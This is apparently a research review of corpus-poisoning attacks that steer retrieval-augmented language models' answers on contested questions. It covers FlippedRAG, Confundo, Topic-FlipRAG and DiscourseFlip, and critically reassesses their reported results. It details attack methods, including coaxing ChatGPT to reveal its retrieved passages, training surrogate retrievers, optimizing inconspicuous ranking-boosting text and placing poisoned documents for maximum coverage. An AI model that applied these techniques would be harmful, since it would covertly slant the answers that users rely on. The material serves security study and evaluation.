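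The main test used 452 controversial questions and a corpus of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. For each question, the attacker injected 1, 5 or 10 passages and the system retrieved five. The share of relevant genuine pages that the system retrieved fell by 15% to 98%, depending on the number injected. In the worst case, almost everything the generator read came from the attacker, a much larger share than in Yang and colleagues' study, where the average was below two documents in five.

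The answers moved in the direction of the injected passages, and moved further as more passages were injected. Three generators (Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1) shifted by similar amounts when given the same documents. Without an attack, the answers' scores were close to those of the retrieved pages, which also suggests that the models largely reproduced the balance of what they read. The polarization score has no natural unit, so the shifts don't show how many answers changed sides.

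Shifts were larger on these broad questions than on two other datasets with narrower ones, partly because the attack produced less suitable material for the narrower questions. On the Wikipedia questions, 86% to 88% of the generated passages were both more relevant than the genuine ones and slanted in the intended direction, compared with 44% to 50% on a dataset of Reddit conversations. Answers to questions with a strong factual consensus should be even harder to shift, because there are fewer true things to say for the other side.

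Wu and Saxena describe their passages as factually correct, but the evidence for this is weaker than in Yang and colleagues' study. An automatic fact-checker couldn't assess about 70% of the sentences. Of those it could, it found support for 73% to 79%, compared with 63% for the genuine Wikipedia pages. The checker probably makes many mistakes, since it is far less plausible that more than a third of the checkable claims on the Wikipedia pages are wrong. The instruction used to produce the final passages, as printed in the paper, is to write a persuasive article and does not mention accuracy. We can fairly conclude only that the passages would have passed this fact-checker, which doesn't establish that they were true.

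The two studies also gave their generators opposite instructions. Yang and colleagues told the model to use only the documents, while Wu and Saxena told it to think critically and reach its own conclusion instead of summarising. Answers followed the documents under both instructions. Asking for a conclusion may even strengthen this effect, because it discourages the model from setting out the disagreement.

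### Real news articles and the tone of answers

Steering a model with selected facts goes back at least to *BadRAG* in June 2024. Xue and colleagues tested questions about Donald Trump, TikTok and Chinese people, using GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 as generators. In every case, fewer than 5% of answers were negative with a clean corpus. With ten injected passages, the share rose to between 76% and 84% on TikTok, between 53% and 72% on Trump, and between 17% and 37% on Chinese people.

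Invented hostile passages made only about 4% of GPT-4's answers on Trump negative, and real news articles worked far better. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which makes abusive text less likely to influence a model's answers but doesn't do the same for ordinary critical journalism. If so, an attacker does better with true material than with invented abuse, at least against the models of that time.

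*BadRAG* measured tone instead of stance. It also didn't isolate the effect of the document mix, because the passages carried machine-tuned text that made the retriever return them for chosen keywords. It is useful here mainly as an early sign that choosing which documents the model reads might be enough to steer its answers, which the later experiments tested more directly.

### Which document wins when two disagree

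How a mix of documents tilts an answer depends on how the model weighs them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied the simplest case. They gave a model one web paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" on questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. They ran each pair in both orders to control for position.

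Relevance to the question mattered most. In four of the five models tested, all except GPT-4, paragraphs with embeddings closer to that of the question won more often. Wan and colleagues then edited paragraphs and measured the change in win rate. Tying a paragraph more explicitly to the question raised its win rate considerably, even when its content stayed nearly the same. Adding scientific references, or rewriting the paragraph in a more objective or technical style, left the win rate unchanged or slightly lowered it.

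An attacker can therefore use the same quality to get a document retrieved and to sway the model's answer. This also puts honest authors who rely on careful sourcing at a disadvantage. However, these models date from 2023, and newer ones may give more weight to references. Wan and colleagues had also removed any paragraph that failed to persuade the model when shown on its own, so the test left out cases in which a model resisted.

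### Number, repetition and order

Search results usually contain several documents on each side. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions with about nine web passages each, split almost evenly between the sides. Given all the passages on a question, four models tended to agree with the majority, but only 68% to 73% of the time.

In a second test, on 200 questions, Naphade gave each model only passages that contradicted its initial answer, adding more up to a limit of ten. When the passages were distinct, 63% to 68% of answers flipped, after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 passages. When they were paraphrases of a single passage, 70% to 77% flipped, but after an average of 1.7 to 2.2 passages.

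Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as agreement, much as people come to believe a statement they have heard many times. But the comparison between paraphrases and distinct passages may be biased against the distinct passages. The dataset averages fewer than five passages per side, while a language model can produce unlimited paraphrases. Many questions would have run out of distinct passages long before the tenth, and the paper doesn't explain how it allowed for this. The result that one or two opposing passages are often enough doesn't depend on this comparison.

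Repetition had less effect when the model already had one passage from each side. Answers were more stable, and distinct passages again influenced Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four models, more than paraphrases did. The smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in some cases. An attacker who repeats one argument therefore gains most when the model has no passage from the other side.

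*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites work that seems to show the opposite, with duplicates helping little and diverse documents helping a lot. But that work measured accuracy, and repeating a claim can change an answer without making it more accurate. The 2026 paper also cites, alongside Naphade's finding, evidence that source labels and institutional authority shift the balance.

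The order of documents also matters, though less. When given one passage on each side, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the passage supporting that answer came first. Retrieval systems usually put the highest-ranked document first, so a document that ranks well gets a small extra benefit.

### Source labels

Yang and colleagues gave the generator only the text of each document, without a title or source. Wan and colleagues and Naphade also left out web addresses and publication dates. A deployed system may include these details, and a model might give less weight to an article about a smartwatch if the input showed that a rival company published it.

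Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested labels directly, on facts about fictional people, buildings and companies. Because everything was invented, the models had no prior knowledge to fall back on. Each of 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) saw two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and chose between the two values. The source preference is the change in the probability of choosing table A once both tables have a named source:

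$$SP=P(A\mid C')-P(A\mid C)$$

$C$ is the pair of tables without sources, and $C'$ is the same pair with sources. If the model chooses table A 50% of the time without sources and 70% of the time when A is attributed to a government office and B to a social media user, its preference for the government source is 20 percentage points.

The 13 models tended to favour government sources most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven ranked both government sources and newspapers above either kind of individual. All 13 favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

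Repeating a table overturned these rankings, and the number of copies mattered far more than the number of users named as sources. When two social media users each supplied a copy of the same table, every model favoured it over the government's version, and preferences moved by 34 points on average. Preferences moved by 30 points when a single user supplied the table twice, but by only 6 when one copy named both users in its heading.

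Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. This is worrying for contested topics, where an attacker could publish the same argument on many sites. However, the test used forced choices between bare facts in tables, and a source's reputation may have a different effect when the documents make arguments.

### Whether the answer mentions the disagreement

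An answer that follows the majority of its documents does less harm if it also tells the reader about the minority. Models can identify the two sides. Naphade found that they detected a conflict about 90% of the time and assigned documents to the correct side about 76% of the time, with lower accuracy when the set of documents was very one-sided.

Models don't necessarily report the contradictions they detect. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models read texts of about 1,000 words containing two contradictory answers to a factual question. When instructed to reply with only a name, they nearly always gave one answer without mentioning the other. Without that restriction, they pointed out more contradictions but still failed to mention a large majority.

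*Hidden Commitment* (2026) distinguishes between answers that follow one document without mentioning that others contradict it, answers that mention the contradiction but still lean to one side, and answers that leave the matter unresolved. A three-way stance label can't separate the first two kinds. "Most experts favour the mandate" and "There is serious disagreement, but the case for the mandate is stronger" would both count as "for", although the second gives the reader a reason to look further.

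### The model's own prior view

The simplest way to measure a model's prior view, the leaning it has from training, is to ask the question without any documents. Naphade did this and recorded the probability each model gave to "yes". In the test with only contradicting passages, roughly a third of answers never flipped when the passages were distinct. The prior view therefore still affects some answers when every passage contradicts it.

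Naphade also reports that larger models hold on to their priors more firmly. The measure is called plasticity, the average size of the change in the probability of "yes" when the model receives all the documents:

$$PL=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|P(\text{Yes}\mid q_i,D_i)-P(\text{Yes}\mid q_i)\big|$$

$D_i$ is the set of documents for question $q_i$, and $n$ is the number of questions. The paper reports 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.075 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a tenfold difference. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A trend line fitted to ten models predicts about 0.12 for a model of Llama's size, 16 times the reported value for Llama. That reported value also almost exactly matches the change in Llama's average probability of "yes", from 0.681 to 0.688, an average in which moves towards "yes" and "no" cancel. By the trend line, a 70-billion-parameter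 model moves about a third less than a one-billion-parameter model. Larger models may therefore be somewhat more resistant, but probably not by a factor of ten.

A model's priors may also explain why some subjects are harder to steer. Xue and colleagues suggest that models were harder to turn against Chinese people than against TikTok because their training data covered race at length, while TikTok was a fairly recent subject. They didn't test this, and safety training against racist answers seems at least as likely. On factual questions, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that conflicting evidence tended to lower a model's confidence, but not by a statistically significant amount.

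Telling the model to rely only on the documents, as Wan and colleagues also did, is a reasonable way to isolate the documents' effect, but it probably understates the role of the model's prior. A chatbot free to draw on its own knowledge could bring in an argument that all five documents omit. Asking every question four times, with no documents, supporting documents, opposing documents and a balanced set, would separate the two influences fairly well.

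### Newer models and larger corpora

None of these experiments includes the strongest models available in December 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 comes closest, and it followed the documents almost as much as the other models did, which is a reason not to assume that more capable models are immune. The experiments also gave the generator one fixed set of documents. A system that searches several times, and looks for counterarguments when its first results all agree, might behave quite differently.

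It is also uncertain whether the documents would reach the generator. In Yang and colleagues' corpus, seven added documents competed with about 30 ProCon arguments on the same topic and about ten neutral Wikipedia passages. They took 28% to 35% of the top five places, more than their 18.9% share of the ProCon documents, even though nobody had tuned them to rank highly. One possible reason is that a language model wrote them. Wu and Saxena cite earlier research in which retrievers favoured machine-written text, and their own attack relies on this. Their injected passages had even less competition, from about ten genuine passages per question.

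The open web has far more competing pages. If a topic had 3,000 relevant pages, an attacker would need to add about 200 to reach a share of 6.4% and about 700 to reach 18.9%. Search engines may also rank a new or obscure site below established ones, whatever its text contains. A campaign, company or government could still publish several hundred pages, particularly with a language model to write them, and a local election or a new product might have only a few dozen competing pages. An attacker who can get a handful of documents into the top few results doesn't need hundreds, because ranking matters more than the share of pages.

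## Attacks on one contested question at a time

An attacker may be able to take those top few places by editing existing documents instead of publishing hundreds of new pages. In *FlippedRAG*, the attacker picks one question and a target stance, finds documents in the corpus that already take that side, and adds a short piece of text to each document so that the retriever ranks the document higher. The attacker leaves the documents' arguments unchanged. The attacker can't see the retriever's scores, so much of the method is learning to predict them.

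### Imitating the hidden retriever

The attacker starts by getting the system to reveal the passages it retrieves. In March 2025, Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT, with web search switched on, would reproduce its retrieved passages if a user told it to, and that the text matched the linked web pages exactly. They got their own test system to do the same, so each reply gave them the three passages that the hidden retriever had ranked highest for the question. The questions came from MS MARCO, a public collection of Bing searches, so this stage doesn't require controversial topics.

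They then trained a surrogate retriever to prefer the same passages. Training of this kind is called contrastive, because the model learns from contrasts between a passage that the real retriever returned ($d_+$) and others that it ranked lower or did not return ($d_-$). In their July 2024 forerunner to *FlippedRAG*, Chen and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

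$$L=-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\log\frac{R(q,d_+)}{R(q,d_+)+\sum R(q,d_-)}$$

$Q$ is the set of training questions and $R$ is the surrogate's relevance score, which must be positive. The fraction is the returned passage's share of the total score. Suppose the surrogate gives the returned passage a score of 2 and two other passages 1 each. The share is 2/4, and the loss for that question is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training raises the first score to 6 and leaves the others unchanged, the share becomes 6/8 and the loss falls to about 0.29. The surrogate learns which passages should rank higher, which is enough for the attacker even though it never learns the real retriever's scores.

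A model learns little when the losing passages are obviously irrelevant, such as a tyre review set against an article on vegetarianism. The forerunner used random passages, but *FlippedRAG* took many of them from near the top of the untrained surrogate's ranking, so that the surrogate had to learn finer distinctions.

The imitations were decent but not exact. For three of the retrievers, the surrogate and the original shared 57% to 63% of their top ten passages. For comparison, *Order-Disorder* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports 75% for two ranking models that differed only in their random starting point.

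### Making a document rank higher without making it look odd

With a surrogate in hand, the attacker can try out additions and see how each would change a document's rank. *FlippedRAG* takes its method for this from *Order-Disorder*. It searches for a text $t$, to go at the start of document $d$, that maximises

$$R(q,t)+\lambda_1\log P(t)+\lambda_2 f(d,t)$$

- $R(q,t)$ is the surrogate's relevance score for the added text.
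- $P(t)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the text, which is higher for natural sentences than for jumbled words.
- $f(d,t)$ is another model's estimate of how likely it is that the text and the document belong together.
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the last two terms count.

A program builds the text one word at a time and keeps the most promising partial versions. In *FlippedRAG*, the finished text is about 15 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

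The terms conflict because words that make a passage look relevant to a retriever tend to look out of place to a reader, while text that fits in perfectly may not improve the passage's rank. In one test, the researchers took some of the least relevant passages among the top 1,000 for each question and added text to the start of each. Three PhD students then rated samples of the results.

| Text added | Passages moved into the top 20 | Imperceptibility | Fluency |
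|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for relevance, fluency and fit | 4.6% | 0.70 | 4.35 |
| Chosen for relevance alone | 17.2% | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| The question itself | 68.4% | 0.10 | 4.78 |

Dropping the two limits almost quadrupled the number of passages that reached the top 20, but readers then noticed most of the additions. Inserting the question itself worked far better still and was the most fluent option, but readers noticed it just as easily, presumably because a question at the start of an unrelated passage stands out even when it reads well.

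The 4.6% success rate is for passages that started close to the bottom of a long list. The documents in *FlippedRAG* are already about the right topic and may need to move up only a few places, so an attacker may succeed more often with them.

### The *FlippedRAG* experiment

Chen and colleagues used 30 ProCon questions, each with roughly 30 passages on its topic, three of which went into the generator's input. They poisoned 3 to 10 of the passages for each question and ran every test twice, once with "for" as the target stance and once with "against".

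The experiments used four retrievers: Contriever, ANCE, Co-Condenser and a newer one from the Qwen3 family. The generators were Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Vicuna 13B, all open models from 2023 and 2024. In one example, the system's answer before the attack was strongly against corporal punishment in schools. After the attack pushed documents supporting corporal punishment up the ranking, the answer was in favour of it.

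Across 24 settings (four retrievers, three generators and two target stances), the share of answers that moved towards the target (OMSR) ranged from 30% to 57%. The average net movement on the scale from 0 to 2 (signed ASV) ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. The table groups the settings by retriever.

| Retriever | OMSR, lowest to highest | OMSR, average | ASV, lowest to highest | ASV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
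| Contriever | 37% to 53% | 47% | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.57 |
| ANCE | 37% to 57% | 47% | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Co-Condenser | 33% to 43% | 37% | 0.27 to 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 | 30% to 40% | 35% | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.30 |

In every setting, the share of answers that moved was well above the 7% to 10% that moved without an attack, so the attack clearly works. How well it works in any one setting is much less certain, because with 30 topics a single answer changes the result by 3.3 percentage points. If 9 of 30 answers move, the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 48%, and if 17 move, it could be from 39% to 73%. Even the ranges for the lowest and highest results in the experiment overlap, although comparing those results topic by topic would give a sharper test.

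The retriever seems to matter more than the generator. Averaged over all retrievers and both targets, OMSR was 43% with Llama 3, 42% with Mixtral and 39% with Vicuna, a difference of about one topic. Chen and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 and Mixtral are easier to steer because they follow instructions better, but the difference is too small to need an explanation. The average ASV was between 0.42 and 0.44 for all three.

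Some answers moved away from the target. With Co-Condenser, Llama 3 and the target "for", 13 answers moved towards the target, but the net movement was only 9 steps, so other answers must have moved away by at least 4 steps in total. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to randomness in how the models write.

With Contriever, the attack raised the share of top-three passages on the target side by 0.37. If each of those passages displaced one from the other side, the average stance of the documents moved by twice that, or 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 2. Llama 3's answers moved nearly as far, by 0.67 and 0.70 for the two targets. With ANCE and Co-Condenser, the answers moved between 55% and 80% as far as the documents. This fits the experiments with plain one-sided documents, in which answers leaned about as far as their sources. The added text gets a document retrieved, and the document's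 ordinary arguments then shift the answer.

These generators are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but Yang and colleagues found that much newer models also follow the documents they are given, so this is probably not the main weakness of the evidence. A bigger limitation is that three of the four retrievers belong to an older generation. The attack did worst against the newest retriever, though only by about one topic compared with Co-Condenser.

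### Which subjects are easiest to steer

Chen and colleagues also sorted topics into four domains. Averaged over the three generators and both targets, the stance of answers shifted most on government topics (OMSR 56%, ASV 0.69), followed by education (42%, 0.53), health (41%, 0.43) and society (36%, 0.36). They attribute this pattern to the retriever, whose rankings for government and education questions were easier to disturb.

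In an earlier study from 2024, Chen and colleagues found the reverse, using the same website, a simpler version of the attack and two generators. Answers on government topics moved least toward the target, with an ASV of 0.25 for Llama 3 and −0.17 for Qwen1.5 14B, whose answers on average moved away from it. In the other three domains, ASV was between 0.42 and 0.67. They suggested that the models might have had special training on government matters.

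Both explanations are possible, but the differences between domains in both papers are probably noise. The percentages in *FlippedRAG* are consistent with only 13 topics on government, 9 on health, 7 on education and 6 on society, in which case one education topic would change the result by 14 points. The ASV values in the forerunner are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about a dozen answers per domain. These tables don't establish whether health questions are safer than political ones or less safe.

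### More poisoned documents and a larger corpus

Chen and colleagues found that the effect kept growing as the number of poisoned documents rose from 1 to 10, but more slowly after the third. This is expected, because three documents can already fill every place in the generator's input, and further ones mainly help if some fail to rank. An attacker who can add or edit only a few documents can therefore still achieve most of the effect.

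When they also enlarged the corpus from 2,000 to 100,000 documents, the attack weakened slightly at first and then levelled off. However, the extra documents came from MS MARCO, whose passages on everyday searches barely compete with those on a ProCon controversy. Adding more passages on the same 30 topics would have been a harder test.

### How far the headline claims hold up

According to the abstract of *FlippedRAG*, the attack improves the average success rate by 16.7% over baseline methods. The table below gives the main comparison, with Contriever as the retriever and Llama 3 as the generator.

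| Attack | OMSR, target "for" | OMSR, target "against" | ASV, "for" | ASV, "against" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, adapted to opinions | 56.7% | 66.7% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| FlippedRAG | 63.3% | 53.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FlippedRAG without imitation | 43.3% | 40.0% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| One-sided passages from a language model | 40.0% | 36.7% | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 26.7% | 50.0% | 0.03 | 0.47 |

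FlippedRAG's two success rates average 58.3%. Without imitation, when the attack uses an off-the-shelf ranking model instead of the trained surrogate, they average 41.7%. The difference is 16.7 percentage points, so the headline figure seems to describe the gain over this weaker version of the attack.

FlippedRAG shows no gain over the adapted *PoisonedRAG*. Zou and colleagues designed *PoisonedRAG* to plant false answers, and reached a 97% success rate by inserting five texts per question among 2.7 million. To adapt it to opinions, Chen and colleagues had a language model write passages that argue an extreme view, and put the question into each passage. The adapted attack needs no surrogate and no knowledge of the retriever. It averaged 61.7%, slightly better than FlippedRAG, and was ahead on ASV for both targets, by the equivalent of two steps over 30 topics for one target and four for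 the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it did marginally better.

FlippedRAG's 63.3% appears as 53.3% elsewhere in the paper. With the lower figure, its average drops to 53.3% and its lead over the version without imitation drops to 11.7 points. On this evidence, FlippedRAG and *PoisonedRAG* are best regarded as about equally effective, though *PoisonedRAG* is simpler to carry out and much easier for spam filters to spot. The value of FlippedRAG's extra work therefore depends on whether the system has such filters.

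Answers that already take the target side can't add to the OMSR, so the drop from 97% on facts to about 60% on opinions doesn't prove that opinions are harder to change.

The evidence that imitation helps is stronger than the evidence for the headline comparison. With Llama 3, imitation raised OMSR in all six combinations of the three older retrievers and two targets, by two to six topics out of 30. These results are not independent, because they all use the same topics.

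For the row on one-sided passages, a language model wrote a passage in support of one view, and nobody tuned it for any retriever. This achieved about two thirds of FlippedRAG's average success rate. Much of the danger therefore comes from one-sided material that happens to be relevant, and tuning it to rank higher adds to that.

The abstract also claims an average "50% directional shift in the opinion polarity" across the four domains. This most likely refers to ASV, which averages 0.50 over the domain results. The scale has two steps from "against" to "for", so an ASV of 0.50 is half a step, or a quarter of the full range. It doesn't mean half of the answers changed sides, and the average OMSR in the same results is about 44%.

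### A model trained to write the poisoned text

*Confundo* omits the surrogate retriever's imitation stage. The attacker can't query the target system and can only publish a page that the system will later read. Hu and colleagues trained a very small language model (Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters) to write a passage of at most 40 tokens for a given question. The attacker then places the passage inside an ordinary-looking document.

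Nobody has a collection of ideal poisoned texts to train on, so the model learns by trial and error. It writes several texts for the same question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the texts with above-average rewards more likely in future. The reward for a text is a sum:

$$R=R_{\text{ret}}+R_{\text{gen}}+R_{\text{lex}}+R_{\text{ppl}}$$

The retrieval reward $R_{\text{ret}}$ is higher when the text shares words with the question and is close to it in the embedding spaces of three public models. $R_{\text{gen}}$ is 1 if a small stand-in generator, given only this text, answers the question with the desired slant, and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{lex}}$ repeats both checks with reworded versions of the question, and $R_{\text{ppl}}$ discourages gibberish by penalising text that is hard for a language model to predict.

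Deployed systems usually split long pages into chunks before indexing them, and a cut in the wrong place can ruin a planted passage. During training, the program therefore also splits each text at a random point and rewards the better half, so the model learns to write passages that still work after being split. On factual questions, leaving out this training for real-world conditions reduced the attack's success rate from 88% to about 60%.

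The biggest difference between Confundo and *FlippedRAG* is $R_{\text{gen}}$. FlippedRAG's added text only has to raise the document's rank, but Confundo's also has to change what the generator writes.

Hu and colleagues tried to make answers to ProCon questions negative. Without poisoning, 6% of the answers from a system built on Qwen3 8B were negative. The share was 60% with Confundo and at most 10% with *FlippedRAG* and *Topic-FlipRAG*. Results with Llama 3 8B were similar. Hu and colleagues suggest that the texts from the earlier attacks either weren't retrieved or had little influence on the generator.

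The rise from 6% to 60% is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison with the other two attacks favours Confundo. The test measured tone with a sentiment classifier, and Confundo was trained using rewards from another such classifier. The other two attacks are designed to change stance, so their 10% on this test is compatible with the 30% to 57% that Chen and colleagues measured.

Confundo also had the advantage of training against the target system's retriever, which was one of the three embedding models that supplied its retrieval reward. This may not have mattered much, since on factual questions Confundo's texts also reached the top results of other retrievers. A comparison on stance labels, with a retriever not used in training and the same number of documents for each attack, would show how much better Confundo is.

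Attacks aimed at one question generally work less well when users reword it. On factual questions, Confundo's success rate fell by only 7% when users phrased the question differently, while those of four earlier attacks fell by 40% to 50%. Hu and colleagues didn't repeat this test for opinions, but FlippedRAG tunes each addition to a single wording, and people ask about vegetarianism in many ways.

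## Attacks across a whole topic and the topics around it

People ask about a controversy in hundreds of ways. A parent considering vegetarianism may ask about iron, school lunches or the price of beans and never type "Should people become vegetarian?" An attacker who repeated a single-question attack for each question, at five documents per question, would need 500 documents to cover a hundred questions. Two later attacks from the same Wuhan group as *FlippedRAG* use each document to target many questions. Topic-FlipRAG targets a set of questions on one topic, while DiscourseFlip also targets questions about the people, events and issues connected with that topic.

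### Why one document struggles to cover many questions

A retriever gives each document a single embedding vector, and the document scores highest on a question whose vector points in the same direction. The vectors for twenty different questions point in different directions, so one document cannot match them all exactly. The best compromise is a document whose vector points toward the middle of the twenty.

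If every arrow has length 1, the highest possible score on a single question is 1. For $n$ questions whose average similarity to one another is $s$, no document can have an average score above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)s}{n}}$$

which is the length of the average of the question arrows. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues used ProCon questions with an average similarity of about 0.7 within a topic. With 20 such questions, the ceiling is 0.85. They also used a more varied set of Bing searches with an average similarity of about 0.5, for which it is 0.72. An article devoted entirely to school lunches faces no such limit on the school-lunch question. Real documents score well below these ceilings, so the figures only illustrate how the handicap grows as the questions become more varied.

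A high average score isn't enough either, because the document has to outrank competing documents on each question separately. Suppose the generator receives three documents, and two poisoned documents on vegetarianism have these scores.

| | Children's health | School lunches | Climate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for third place | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | |
| Document A | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
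| Document B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Document A has the higher average but reaches the generator for only one question, while document B reaches it for all three. A black-box attacker can't see the scores in the first row, so optimizing the average is a reasonable fallback.

### How Topic-FlipRAG edits a document

Topic-FlipRAG starts from a document that already takes the attacker's side. In the first stage, a language model makes light edits to add subtopics the document lacks. An article on animal suffering might gain a phrase about school lunches and another about vitamins, each worded to favour vegetarianism.

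Two limits keep the edits light. The edit distance, a measure of how much of the text has changed, may be at most 0.2, and the new version's similarity in meaning to the original must be at least 0.85. A program checks each batch of candidates and requests milder edits if every candidate breaks a limit, or bolder ones if some pass but use less than three quarters of the permitted editing. After five rounds, the attacker keeps the candidate with the highest average relevance to the topic's questions, as estimated by a public ranking model.

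Each round must also preserve the document's stance. When Gong and colleagues removed this requirement, the edited documents became more neutral, apparently because the language model introduced its own, more balanced treatment of the subject.

The second stage adds about ten tokens to the end of the document. A program uses the same public ranking model to pick tokens that raise the document's average relevance to all the questions. Unlike FlippedRAG, the attack does not try to imitate the hidden retriever. The attacker hopes that what works on one ranking model will work on another.

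### How well the edited documents rank

The Bing test used 29 topics from MS MARCO, with about 22 questions each. For each topic, Gong and colleagues took a passage ranked near the bottom of a list of 1,000 and tuned it against the same model that did the ranking. The passages rose 521 places on average, compared with 74 for an adapted version of *PoisonedRAG*. But only 18% of them reached the top 50, and a system that uses three documents would have left out nearly all of the rest. The test shows that one document can rise in the rankings for many questions at once, but not that a very irrelevant document can get into an answer.

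The ProCon test comes closer to an actual attack, because the topics had far fewer competing passages and the final rankings came from retrievers that the attacker hadn't tuned against. For each topic, the attacker edited the five least relevant documents on the target side. The table averages the results over both target stances. For the stance figures, it also averages over two generators, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and subtracts the variation in clean answers.

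| Retriever | Rise in target-side share of the top three, Topic-FlipRAG | Same, adapted PoisonedRAG | ASV above clean, Topic-FlipRAG | Same, adapted PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (the model used for tuning) | 41 points | 16 points | not tested | not tested |
| Contriever | 24 points | 10 points | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| ANCE | 20 points | 12 points | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| DPR | 18 points | 11 points | 0.21 | 0.13 |

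The attack had about half as much effect on a hidden retriever's rankings as on the visible ranking model's, but it still changed answers. With Contriever, ASV rose by 0.25, equivalent to a quarter of the answers moving one step towards the target. For example, the answer to "Binge-watching: addictive or relaxing?" was balanced before the attack and afterwards stressed either relaxation or addiction, depending on the attacker's target.

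FlippedRAG raised the target side's share of the top three by 37 points with the same retriever, so covering a whole topic seems to dilute the effect. But the comparison is loose, because FlippedRAG wasn't limited to the least relevant documents. When Gong and colleagues instead edited the five most relevant documents, which a real attacker would probably choose, the rise in one test went from 28 to 37 points and ASV from 0.64 to 0.72.

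Topic-FlipRAG's lead over *PoisonedRAG* is less impressive because the adapted PoisonedRAG attack in this comparison only put one randomly chosen question at the start of an existing document, whereas the version that matched FlippedRAG used newly written one-sided passages. Nobody has compared Topic-FlipRAG with the easiest alternative for an attacker, which is writing a handful of one-sided articles that each cover several subtopics.

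The subject of the question made little difference. The ASV above clean, averaged over all three retrievers, both generators and both targets, was 0.25 for society and culture, 0.24 for government, 0.21 for health and 0.18 for education. Society was the hardest domain to steer in *FlippedRAG*, which also suggests that such differences are mostly noise.

### What each stage contributes

Gong and colleagues also ran the attack with one stage missing.

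| Version of the attack | Target-side share of the top three | ASV, Llama 3.1 | ASV, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 43% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Light edits only | 51% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Tuned string only | 59% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Both | 70% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The tuned string improved the rankings twice as much as the edits did, but the two had nearly the same effect on answers. The edits therefore seem to help in another way, perhaps because the generator can use a document that discusses the subtopic. With Llama, the two stages together raised ASV by 0.37, well above the sum of their separate effects, 0.23.

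These figures probably overstate the attack's general effect. The ablation seems to cover only society topics with the target "against", since its clean and attacked values for both generators are identical to the main results for that combination. For Llama, the attack worked best on this combination. The ablation is therefore better evidence of how the stages compare than of how strong they are.

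Both generators are small. Promptfoo's *Topic-Flip RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, lists GPT-4o and o4-mini among the models the paper tested, but gives no results for either. *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a public release of the code and data, so others can check the findings or try them on newer models. Promptfoo's entry records no independent reproduction.

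### From a topic to the network around it

Topic-FlipRAG's questions all concern the topic directly, so an operator worried about one controversy knows which answers to inspect. *DiscourseFlip* targets questions on related topics that an operator might not think to check. Gong and colleagues call the controversy itself the root topic. When the root topic is the AI bubble, for instance, the network of topics around it includes Microsoft's shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash.

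GPT-5-mini suggested the related subjects for each of the 40 root topics, and the researchers kept those that matched a Wikipedia entry. The model then wrote three short opinion questions on each subject, and one was chosen at random. Each question had to name its subject but was supposed to mention the root topic only where necessary.

Gong and colleagues built the corpus from the open web by running all 5,843 questions through the Brave search engine and saving the top 100 results, cut into passages of up to 512 tokens. This produced 679,402 passages, or about 17,000 per root topic, compared with about 30 per topic in *FlippedRAG*. The attacker could add only ten documents per root topic, and the generator read the top five passages for each question. In this respect, *DiscourseFlip* is a much harder and more realistic test than the earlier ones.

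### Spreading ten documents over a network

With ten documents and an average of 146 questions per root topic, the attacker has to decide which document should cover which questions. Gong and colleagues treat this as a maximum-coverage problem, a standard problem in computer science:

$$\max_{P}\ \frac{1}{|N(A)|}\left|\bigcup_{p\in P}S(p)\right|$$

$A$ is the root topic, $N(A)$ is the set of questions in its network, and $P$ is the set of poisoned documents. $S(p)$ is the set of questions for which the retriever returns document $p$ and the answer moves to the target stance. The union counts each question once, however many documents cover it.

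Suppose an attacker can place two documents to influence six questions around vegetarianism, and has three drafts to choose from.

| Question | Draft 1, a general essay | Draft 2, on family meals | Draft 3, on land use |
|---|---|---|---|
| School lunches | yes | yes | |
| Protein for children | yes | yes | |
| Cattle emissions | yes | | yes |
| Deforestation | yes | | yes |
| Meat prices | | yes | |
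| Farm jobs | | | yes |

The general essay covers four of the six questions, the most of any draft, but adding either of the other drafts raises the total only to five. The drafts on family meals and land use cover three questions each, and together they cover all six.

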